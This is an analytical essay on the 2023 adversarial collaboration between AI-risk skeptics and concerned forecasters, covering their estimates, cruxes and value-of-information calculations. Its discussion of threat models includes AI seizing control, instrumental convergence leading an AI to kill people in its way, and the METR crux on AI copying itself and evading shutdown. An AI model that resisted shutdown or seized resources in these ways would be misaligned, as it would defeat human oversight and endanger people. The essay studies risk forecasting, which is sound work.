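Many participants in the 2022 tournament thought the discussion of AI had been too thin to change anyone's mind. In April and May 2023, the organizers tried again with fewer people and only the subject of AI. They asked 11 people who were skeptical about the risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it to work out together why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Ada's and Ben's estimates come from these medians.

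Rosenberg and colleagues published their report in March 2024. It lists every participant's first and last forecasts and the reasons people gave for changing them. An article with a slightly different list of authors, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The report's subtitle refers to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's refers only to its "limits".

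### How the project worked

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with either fewer than 1 million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the organizers or other participants. The organizers looked for concerned participants first by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then by searching more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They wanted people who could explain their views clearly and would probably give an estimate above 10%.

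The organizers asked for 3 to 10 hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the skeptics had more to do. They read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. The concerned participants had no comparable set of skeptical readings, so the project did more to inform the skeptics about the case for concern than the reverse.

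Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their estimates. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long. Most of the remaining discussion happened on an online forum, where the moderators occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative.

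### How far the medians moved

The table shows the narrowing on both scales, calculated from the reported medians.

| | Start | End | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | |
| Probability gap | 24.9 points | 19.9 points | 20% |
| Ratio of odds | 333 | 208 | |
| Natural log-odds gap | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

The concerned group made almost all the movement in percentage points (5 out of 5.02), but only about three fifths of it in log-odds. The skeptics made the rest, because their increase of 0.02 points raised their odds by a fifth.

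The skeptics' median moved by 0.8 decibans and the concerned group's by 1.2, while the original gap between them was 25 decibans. Both changes were barely perceptible by Good's standard of about one deciban.

By the precaution thresholds used earlier, the concerned group's change settled a disagreement about measures costing $160 trillion to $200 trillion, while the skeptics' change settled one about measures costing $800 billion to $960 billion. Governments are much more likely to face decisions about measures in the second range.

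Each group's median moved because one person changed their answer. The median of 11 answers is the sixth-highest. The concerned participant in sixth place went from 25% to 20% and was still sixth. If this person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would not have changed. The skeptics' median would have stayed at 0.1% if one skeptic hadn't gone up to 0.12%.

The skeptics' median rose, but their individual estimates moved in both directions. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one didn't change, and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives an increase from about 0.02% to 0.06%, but about two thirds of that increase comes from correcting the typing error. So it isn't clear that the skeptics as a group became more worried. The concerned group moved more clearly in one direction, since six people lowered their estimates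 and nobody raised one.

### Why the estimates changed

Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried credited government and public responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, the largest change in percentage points in either group, partly because of a public statement about AI risk by leading figures in the field. Another, whose change moved the median, said that reactions to AI had been more serious than expected. The third had thought more carefully about regulation, perhaps encouraged by the project.

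A fourth participant went from 65% to 55% and did attribute the change to the discussions, which had led them to take more seriously the possibility that AI seizes control without killing everyone. That outcome doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the project's definition. The participant now gave it a 10% probability, so the drop doesn't show less concern about losing control to AI. A fifth had found that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought, and the sixth gave no reason.

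If the policy news was reassuring, it should have reassured the skeptics too. The fall from 25% to 20% cuts the odds by a quarter. If the skeptics had also cut their odds by a quarter, they would have gone from 0.1% to 0.075%, and the gap in percentage points would still have narrowed by 20%. Shared news could explain all the narrowing in percentage points, without either group persuading the other.

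The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over people but wouldn't yet be clearly superior to them. Another halved an estimate of 0.2% after breaking the path to catastrophe into steps and getting a much lower number. A third had misread the definition, not realizing that a collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction came later.

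One skeptic with an extremely low estimate of AI risk thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that estimate, almost certainly upward. Someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it now, so the skeptic multiplied theirs by ten. They later changed it again with, in their words, "very little in the way of logic".

Groups chosen for extreme views may also move toward the middle without any debate. If people's answers vary from day to day, someone picked for an unusually low answer will probably give a higher one next time. But much of that movement should have happened before the project's first forecast. The organizers had picked the skeptics for their 2022 answers. By the start of the project, two of the skeptics were already above the 1% limit, at 1.5% and 3%, although the question had also become a little broader. Three of the concerned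 participants started at 10% or lower, below what the organizers had expected.

Seeing other people's numbers may also have had an effect. One skeptic doubled a very low estimate only because most of the others were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. The organizers had no comparison group that answered the same question on the same dates without taking part, so they couldn't separate the effects of debate, news and repeated questioning. The study can therefore show that the debate didn't produce a large convergence, but not how much of the small one came from the debate.

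### Agreement on wider questions

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about longer-term outcomes. Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably arrive by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned.

The survey also covered severe harm from AI within the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

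| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Probability gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 47 |
| Severe harm from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 points | 6.5 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.6 |
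| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 1.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups were closer on AI killing more than 60% of people than on existential catastrophe. They were closer in odds but further apart in percentage points. The same is true of severe harm by 2100, which also includes less extreme outcomes. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years brings the groups closer on both scales.

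The groups expected severe harm at very different times. The concerned participants gave it a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the period. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%, so they expected more risk after 2100 than the concerned group did. The skeptics' estimates imply an average risk of about 0.1% a year until 2200, while the concerned group's estimates imply a fall from about 0.45% a year in this century to 0.03% a year in the next.

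These medians are only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up. The skeptics' three medians add up to almost 40%, although their median for avoiding severe harm altogether was 70%.

The two groups' forecasts differed even more on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change wouldn't necessarily be bad.

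The skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but gave humans another 350 years in charge, partly because they thought AI might master most cognitive tasks and still fail at an important few, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought an AI would need physical skills to control resources, and expected those to come later than mental ones. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision.

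The organizers asked a new question, about severe harm over 1,000 years, and found that the answers were close. This is not convergence in the ordinary sense, because nobody moved toward anyone else's estimate. If one engineer expects a bridge to collapse this winter and another expects it to fail at some point in the next two centuries, they agree that it will fail but still disagree about whether to close it tomorrow.

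The two groups may have had different harms in mind, and a broad category can hide such differences. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. But the skeptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a severe fall in well-being by 2100.

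Still, the answers to the wider question rule out one explanation of the disagreement, that the skeptics think AI will always be harmless. Those answers could also affect some decisions. If a research program begun now would reduce the danger equally well in any century, people who care about the distant future should compare the 30% and 40% estimates. If it would help only over the next few decades, they should compare the estimates for this century.

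### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other or didn't understand each other's arguments. At the end of the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers mostly matched. Both listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for lower estimates, and the speed of AI progress as a reason for higher ones.

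A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the skeptics summarized the concerned participants' case, they left out the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. That argument mirrors the skeptics' own argument that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

This difference can greatly change an estimate. Suppose someone thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then about 3%. If the same person thinks survival requires five things to go right, also at 50% each, the chance of extinction is about 97%. A concerned participant called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

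The report calls the evidence against this explanation moderate in one place and strong in another, and "moderate" seems right. The participants engaged much more closely than most people in the tournament had, and most were satisfied with the other group. But some said the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can state an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

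Readers also disagreed about what the skeptics' lack of movement shows. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued that if careful people spend many hours on a long, informal argument and still aren't persuaded, others should trust it less. A participant in the 2023 project replied that the organizers had chosen the skeptics for their low estimates. One of the two experts in the skeptic group thought the result was still informative, since the skeptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

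The skeptics' failure to change their minds is some evidence against the arguments for concern, but weaker evidence than the same result from superforecasters chosen at random. These skeptics had already seen some of the arguments in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so they were unlikely to change their minds even if the arguments were good. The skeptics' own arguments weren't much more persuasive to the concerned group, most of whom either kept their estimates or changed them for other reasons.

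Small changes are also common when experts collaborate with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scientists whether such a project had changed their beliefs or their adversary's. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists often had results from a joint study to discuss. Participants in the AI project had little new evidence apart from the news, so they had less reason to change their estimates.

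The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did disagree about many near-term events, but Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the events they asked about accounted for little of the disagreement about 2100.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration found more support for the third explanation, different expectations about the longer term. The groups disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive and whether it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone. The concerned participants relied partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from interference. On this view, an AI could kill everyone because people were in its way, without being hostile to them.

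Skeptics accepted that this could happen but doubted it was likely. One thought an AI might be just as happy to spend all its time on pure mathematics. Another pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. A concerned participant answered that an AI would have a reason to take the Earth's resources early on, when it most needed them to expand into space.

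One forum exchange shows why arguments like these rarely settled anything. A skeptic asked why an immortal AI would be in any hurry to kill people. A moderator suggested that an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some every year because the universe is expanding, and that humans might build a rival. Another skeptic replied that most resources are outside the Earth, which would be a reason to leave quickly. The first skeptic doubted that a superintelligent being would care so much about resources. Each reply was reasonable, but nobody could point to an observation that would decide between them.

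The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, that societies respond to danger, and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. They also started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents.

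Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves. Each group also said it would learn more if experts of its own kind changed their minds than if the other group's experts did.

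*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the premises behind such disagreements as definitional, factual, causal or moral. In the 2023 project, whether a takeover with survivors counts as a catastrophe is a definitional question, when advanced AI will arrive is a factual one, and how intelligence is linked to dangerous goals is a causal one. Moral differences seem to have mattered less, since several skeptics considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

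"Worldview" may be too strong a word for the differences in reasoning. One reader objected that we would first need to know whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

Another reader suggested that their position forces them to argue this way. AI has never killed everyone, so a skeptic can point to history, but someone who expects the future to be different has to explain how. The superforecaster agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so a position that needs one is less likely to be true. That is a fair reason to start with a low estimate but a weaker reason to keep one near 0.1%, since skeptics also need a theory to explain why the history of earlier technologies applies to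 machines that outperform people at almost everything.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the two groups reason differently in other debates. The most useful topic would be one where the skeptics had to argue against the historical record and the concerned participants could rely on it. If the groups then swapped styles of argument, the difference in style would come from the positions they were defending. If they kept their styles, it would be more plausible that they had different worldviews.

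The individual forecasts also nearly met between the two groups and varied widely within each. By the end, the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. The concerned group's estimates ran from 2.4% to 55%, a range more than twice the gap between the groups' medians in percentage points. The skeptics' estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a range nearly twice that gap when both are measured in log-odds. Any explanation based on two worldviews fails to account for these differences within the groups.

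## Whether events before 2030 would close the gap

Ada and Ben can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, but they might name an earlier event that would change their minds. Participants in the 2023 project spent much of their time looking for such events. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, and nearly all the project's cruxes have a deadline of about 2030. The best crux would close about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant on the project's own measure, and less than 2% in log-odds.

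### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned about 11 promising ones into yes-or-no questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these. They spent about an hour on each of four more, three of which were more careful versions of earlier questions.

For each question, people estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. Call the crux $C$ and the catastrophe $U$. The staff then calculated what each person should believe if the answer was no:

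$$P(U\mid\neg C)=\frac{P(U)-P(C)\,P(U\mid C)}{1-P(C)}$$

Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening and would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should rise to 29.7%. Some answers are contradictory. A person who puts the risk at 1% can't give a 20% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 10%, because that possibility alone would put the risk at 2% or more. The researchers dropped 13 sets of answers, about 2% of the total, for this kind of inconsistency.

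A forecast of the risk "if the answer is yes" can account for only the event's effects, or also for what the event would reveal. If the US government adopted strict AI laws, for example, the laws might make AI safer, but their adoption might also show that AI had become dangerous enough to frighten legislators. Most participants seem to have considered both, so someone whose estimate would rise after the laws passed didn't necessarily think the laws were harmful.

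### How much an answer would teach one person

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their own forecast of the risk. It averages the KL divergence, the expected gain on the logarithmic score from replacing the old estimate with the new one, over the two possible answers:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U\mid\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

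$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose Ben, at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. He would go up to 28% if it did and down to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information (VOI) is then 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms as the project did.

An alarming event can have a low VOI if it is unlikely enough. The skeptics' median estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters within three years of each other, the later one killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion in damage. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn very little from the question. VOI is zero if neither answer would change the person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of the project's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic called Eve. Her estimate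 was 3%, and it would have stayed there whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and caused casualties.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many participants had estimates near zero, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. But their measure, KL divergence, makes the second change nearly nine times as large as the first (0.0015 against 0.00017). KL divergence falls between squared distance and log-odds. Squared distance, which the Brier score uses, makes the second change 900 times as large as the first, while log-odds make the first about three times as large as the second.

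The order the researchers wanted does appear if we divide each figure by the most that the person could learn. That maximum is what they would expect to gain from an oracle who told them for certain whether the catastrophe would happen:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, point out that this maximum is the entropy, information theory's standard measure of uncertainty, of the ultimate question. A crux's percentage of the maximum is therefore the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. The maximum is 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.18 for someone at 15%, so the two changes are 4.9% and 0.8% of the maximum, respectively. Ben's crux is 2.1% of his maximum.

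People with low estimates have a low VOI on any version of the measure, even if they are open to changing their minds. If Ada's estimate is 0.1%, she can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone at one in a million, who should see at most a one in a thousand chance of reaching 0.1%.

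### How much an answer would narrow a disagreement

Two people can both learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between estimates $a$ and $b$ by adding the KL divergences in both directions. This is the sum of what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right.

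They don't mention that this sum has a very simple form. Writing it out and collecting the terms gives

$$D(a\,\|\,b)+D(b\,\|\,a)=(a-b)\log\frac{a}{b}-(a-b)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}=(a-b)\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

The measure of disagreement is the probability gap multiplied by the log-odds gap. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 99% likely and puts the risk of doom at 60%, while Bob thinks AGI is 1% likely and puts the risk at 1%. Their probabilities of doom differ by 0.59 and the ratio of their odds is 148.5, so their disagreement is $0.59\times\log_{10}148.5=1.28$, which matches the published figure.

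Call this measure $J$. The VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer:

$$\text{VOD}=J_{\text{now}}-\big[\bar p\,J_{\text{yes}}+(1-\bar p)\,J_{\text{no}}\big]$$

The weight $\bar p$ is the midpoint, in log-odds, between the two people's probabilities of a yes. For Alice and Bob it is 50%. If AGI arrives, both would put the risk at 60%, and their disagreement would be zero. If it doesn't, Alice would stay at 60% while Bob would drop to 0.4%, and their disagreement would be about 1.5. The average of the two disagreements is about 0.77, so the VOD is 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

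Because the measure multiplies the two gaps, a change that looks small in one of them can still reduce the product substantially. In the earlier example, Ada's move from 0.1% to 1% closes 42% of the product, and Ben's move from 25% to 15% closes 47%. The product is a reasonable way to count both moves as important, but it is harder to interpret than either gap. It also shrinks when both people accept the same good news, as the probability gap does.

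On this measure, the 2023 project produced more agreement than its organizers' description suggests. The group medians moved enough to close 27% of the product, about five times as much as the best crux is expected to close.

### The best convergent crux

The table gives the results for eight of the questions. "Value" is the median percentage of the maximum VOI, and the last column is the change in disagreement for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Except where noted, the events have to happen by about 2030.

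| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Value, concerned | Value, skeptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | Narrows 5.35% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | Narrows 2.11% |
| AI efficiency improves 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | Narrows 1.43% |
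| Superforecasters' median risk is at least 5% in 2030 | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | Narrows 0.57% |
| US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Widens 0.03% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% | Widens 1.64% |
| US adopts at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | Widens 7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | Widens 10.33% |

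The most convergent question concerned METR, an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, compared with seven for the runner-up.

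The researchers illustrate the result with the median pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise is 22.17%. The table compares the measures, calculated from their forecasts.

| | Now | If yes | If no | Average after the answer | Expected narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | | |
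| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | | |
| Probability gap | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points | 21.7 points | 4.6% |
| Ratio of odds | 148 | 199 | 123 | | |
| Natural log-odds gap | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.81 | 4.92 | 1.7% |
| Product of the two gaps, base 10 | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 5.3% |

The last row agrees with the reported 5.35%, apart from rounding. But Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a narrowing of 1.22 points. They appear to have taken 5.35% of 22.7, although the 5.35% refers to the product and not to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points gives a narrowing of about 1.04. The difference is small, and the report's abstract rounds the figure to 1 point.

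All of the expected convergence comes from the case in which nobody finds these abilities. Yael's estimate of the risk would then fall by 3.5 points, while Blake's would hardly change. If evaluators did find them, Yael's estimate would rise much more than Blake's, and the two would end up further apart on every measure.

If Blake interpreted a "no" exactly as Yael does, Blake's odds would fall by about a fifth, like Yael's. The gap would still shrink to 19.2 percentage points, but the log-odds gap would stay the same. This is therefore the best crux mostly because the news might be reassuring, which would narrow the gap in points even if Blake and Yael still disagreed about everything else.

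The expected narrowing also depends on whose probability of a "yes" we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 percentage points, apart from a tiny effect from Blake's side, because Yael's present estimate is already the average of what Yael expects to believe later. With Blake's 15%, the gap is expected to shrink by 8%. The reported narrowing comes from using a compromise between the two probabilities. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, and one will remain more worried whatever the answer, neither should expect the answer to narrow their gap in percentage points.

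Blake wasn't typical of the skeptics, whose median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities. If Yael were paired with a skeptic who gave those median answers, that finding would reduce the ratio of their odds from about 297 to 43, closing a third of the gap in log-odds. But it would also widen the gap between their probabilities from 22.8 to 29.5 percentage points.

One reason a skeptic might not react is that they imagine a mild version of the event. A participant, James, pointed out that the AI might only barely have the three abilities, and that nobody would need to have been harmed. The finding might also lead people to improve their safeguards. A concerned participant might instead imagine an AI that defeats a government's attempts to switch it off. These two participants would give very different conditional forecasts but might react similarly to what actually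 happened, so the cruxes could be more useful than they look.

The concerned participants didn't all react alike either. One would add ten percentage points to their estimate because dangerous AI would be coming sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, because evaluators good enough to reveal such behavior by 2030 might be good enough to help prevent a disaster.

### Could one question settle a large disagreement?

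The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. That may often be true, but the laws of probability don't require it. In an example from the full report, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove an expected 99.3% of their disagreement.

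If the real participants had been like that, the method would have shown it. The weak results are therefore good evidence that different expectations about these events explain little of the gap. They are weaker evidence about events before 2030 in general, since someone may think of a better question. Several cruxes together could also explain more of the gap than any one of them. We can't just add up their effects, because an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write better AI. The researchers didn't ask participants in the 2023 project how they would react to combinations of events.

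Each participant's own best question scored somewhat higher than the group results. If participants could each learn the answer to only the question most informative for them, the median gain would be 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. These figures are probably a little too high, because when someone gives dozens of quick and partly careless answers, the one that looks most informative is likely to score high partly because of error.

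### Each side trusts its own experts

For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. If the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, the skeptics' median would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%. The concerned group would learn a little from a change among superforecasters, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimate.

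If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so most participants probably weren't planning just to follow the crowd. One skeptic, Gus, said the alignment researchers seemed to think so differently from him that their change of mind might not be a reason to change his own, depending on why they had changed.

However, such a question does little to help resolve the disagreement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, so they were partly saying that they would be persuaded if people like themselves were. We can't learn from either group's answer what evidence would be persuasive.

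The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent. In its median pair, Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would go down to 15% if the researchers became less worried and up to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire wouldn't move either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried and Claire gave them 1%, which makes the compromise about 4.8%. So the researchers probably won't change their minds, and Riley will probably become more worried.

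Rosenberg and colleagues report that this would increase the disagreement by 10.33%, from 30 to 33.1 percentage points. They seem to have made the same mistake as before, since averaging the gaps in points gives 32.9. In log-odds, the expected increase is only 0.6%. Claire's figure may also be a mistake, because the only skeptic who started at 0.0000001% later corrected this typing error to 0.0001%. The correction would hardly change the result, since the expected increase on the project's measure would be 10.8%.

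The concerned group cared more about questions on alignment, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top cruxes didn't overlap, apart from trust in their own peers. That is true when they rank the skeptics' questions by absolute VOI, but if we rank them by percentage of the maximum, the METR question comes second, and it was also among the concerned group's top five. So evaluations of what AI systems can do may be more useful common ground than the absolute ranking suggests.

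### Questions that would change almost nothing

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group:

- whether AI alone would write several published review articles and top-ten phone apps
- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether at least four peer-reviewed studies would show AI systems pursuing instrumental goals, such as gaining resources
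- whether at least 40% of a panel of scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents pursue such goals
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ greatly on the importance of AI
- whether the US would require testing before companies deploy AI systems

Some of these questions look important to the debate. But many participants didn't see a clear connection between 4% growth and AI risk. They also thought such growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The two questions about instrumental goals may have failed because of their wording. One participant thought such behavior would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. The idea itself mattered to both groups, and the METR question covered something closely related.

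Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the groups' ranges didn't overlap. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum, but people disagreed about what the answer would mean. If the growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change. Measuring growth more precisely won't settle this disagreement, because some thought the growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

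Many of the rankings are also unreliable. When the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, the order of most questions changed easily. The concerned group's top few questions stayed largely the same, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

More time to think could reverse the direction of an answer. When asked to suppose that two AI disasters happened, the concerned group raised its median estimate to 37% in the ten-minute version of the question but lowered it to 17% in the one-hour version. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may have come to see the disasters as warnings that would make governments act, but a result that changes direction like this is weak evidence.

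### Looking for better questions

To find better questions, McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for the institute between May 2022 and October 2023. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability. Most described a series of increasingly strong warning signs, often with one event for each of three dates. Their answers formed conditional trees, diagrams that show how each earlier event would change the probability of extinction. The staff turned the suggested events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were.

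The researchers compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.025$). Among questions with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't significant.

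The best question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and people would respond ineffectively. It averaged 6.3% of the maximum. The best question with a 2030 deadline scored 3.6%. It was whether AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The best of the popular questions, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, scored only 0.28%.

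This is encouraging, but the popular questions were easy to beat because people on forecasting sites had chosen them for being interesting in themselves, not for what they would show about extinction. The comparison also used only skeptical superforecasters' judgments. It measured how much they would learn but did not measure whether they would end up closer to the experts. As in the 2023 project, superforecasters were most interested in concrete harms caused by AI, while experts also valued questions about alignment.

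### What events have settled by late 2026

In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of AI. That appears to settle the crux about mathematics, which covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. To settle the crux formally, a panel would still have to agree that people had found the key parts of the proof by prompting an AI system.

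The concerned group had given this a 10% chance by 2030, and the skeptics 20%. If their forecasts were sincere, the event should hardly affect their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Presumably many participants thought that skill at mathematics is little evidence of what an AI would want or whether people could control it.

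Respondents may still learn more from the proof than they expected. The question specified only a deadline, but the proof came more than three years before it, alongside other advances in AI. Someone who spent ten minutes answering in 2023 probably imagined a more isolated success.

The METR question can resolve "yes" at any time before the end of 2030, but it can't resolve "no" until then. The expected convergence between Blake and Yael depends on a "no". An early "yes" would move their estimates further apart, while evidence for a "no" would build up slowly. If Yael had spread the 31.5% chance of a "yes" evenly over the whole period, reaching December 2026 without one would lower Yael's estimate only from 22.9% to about 21.6%.

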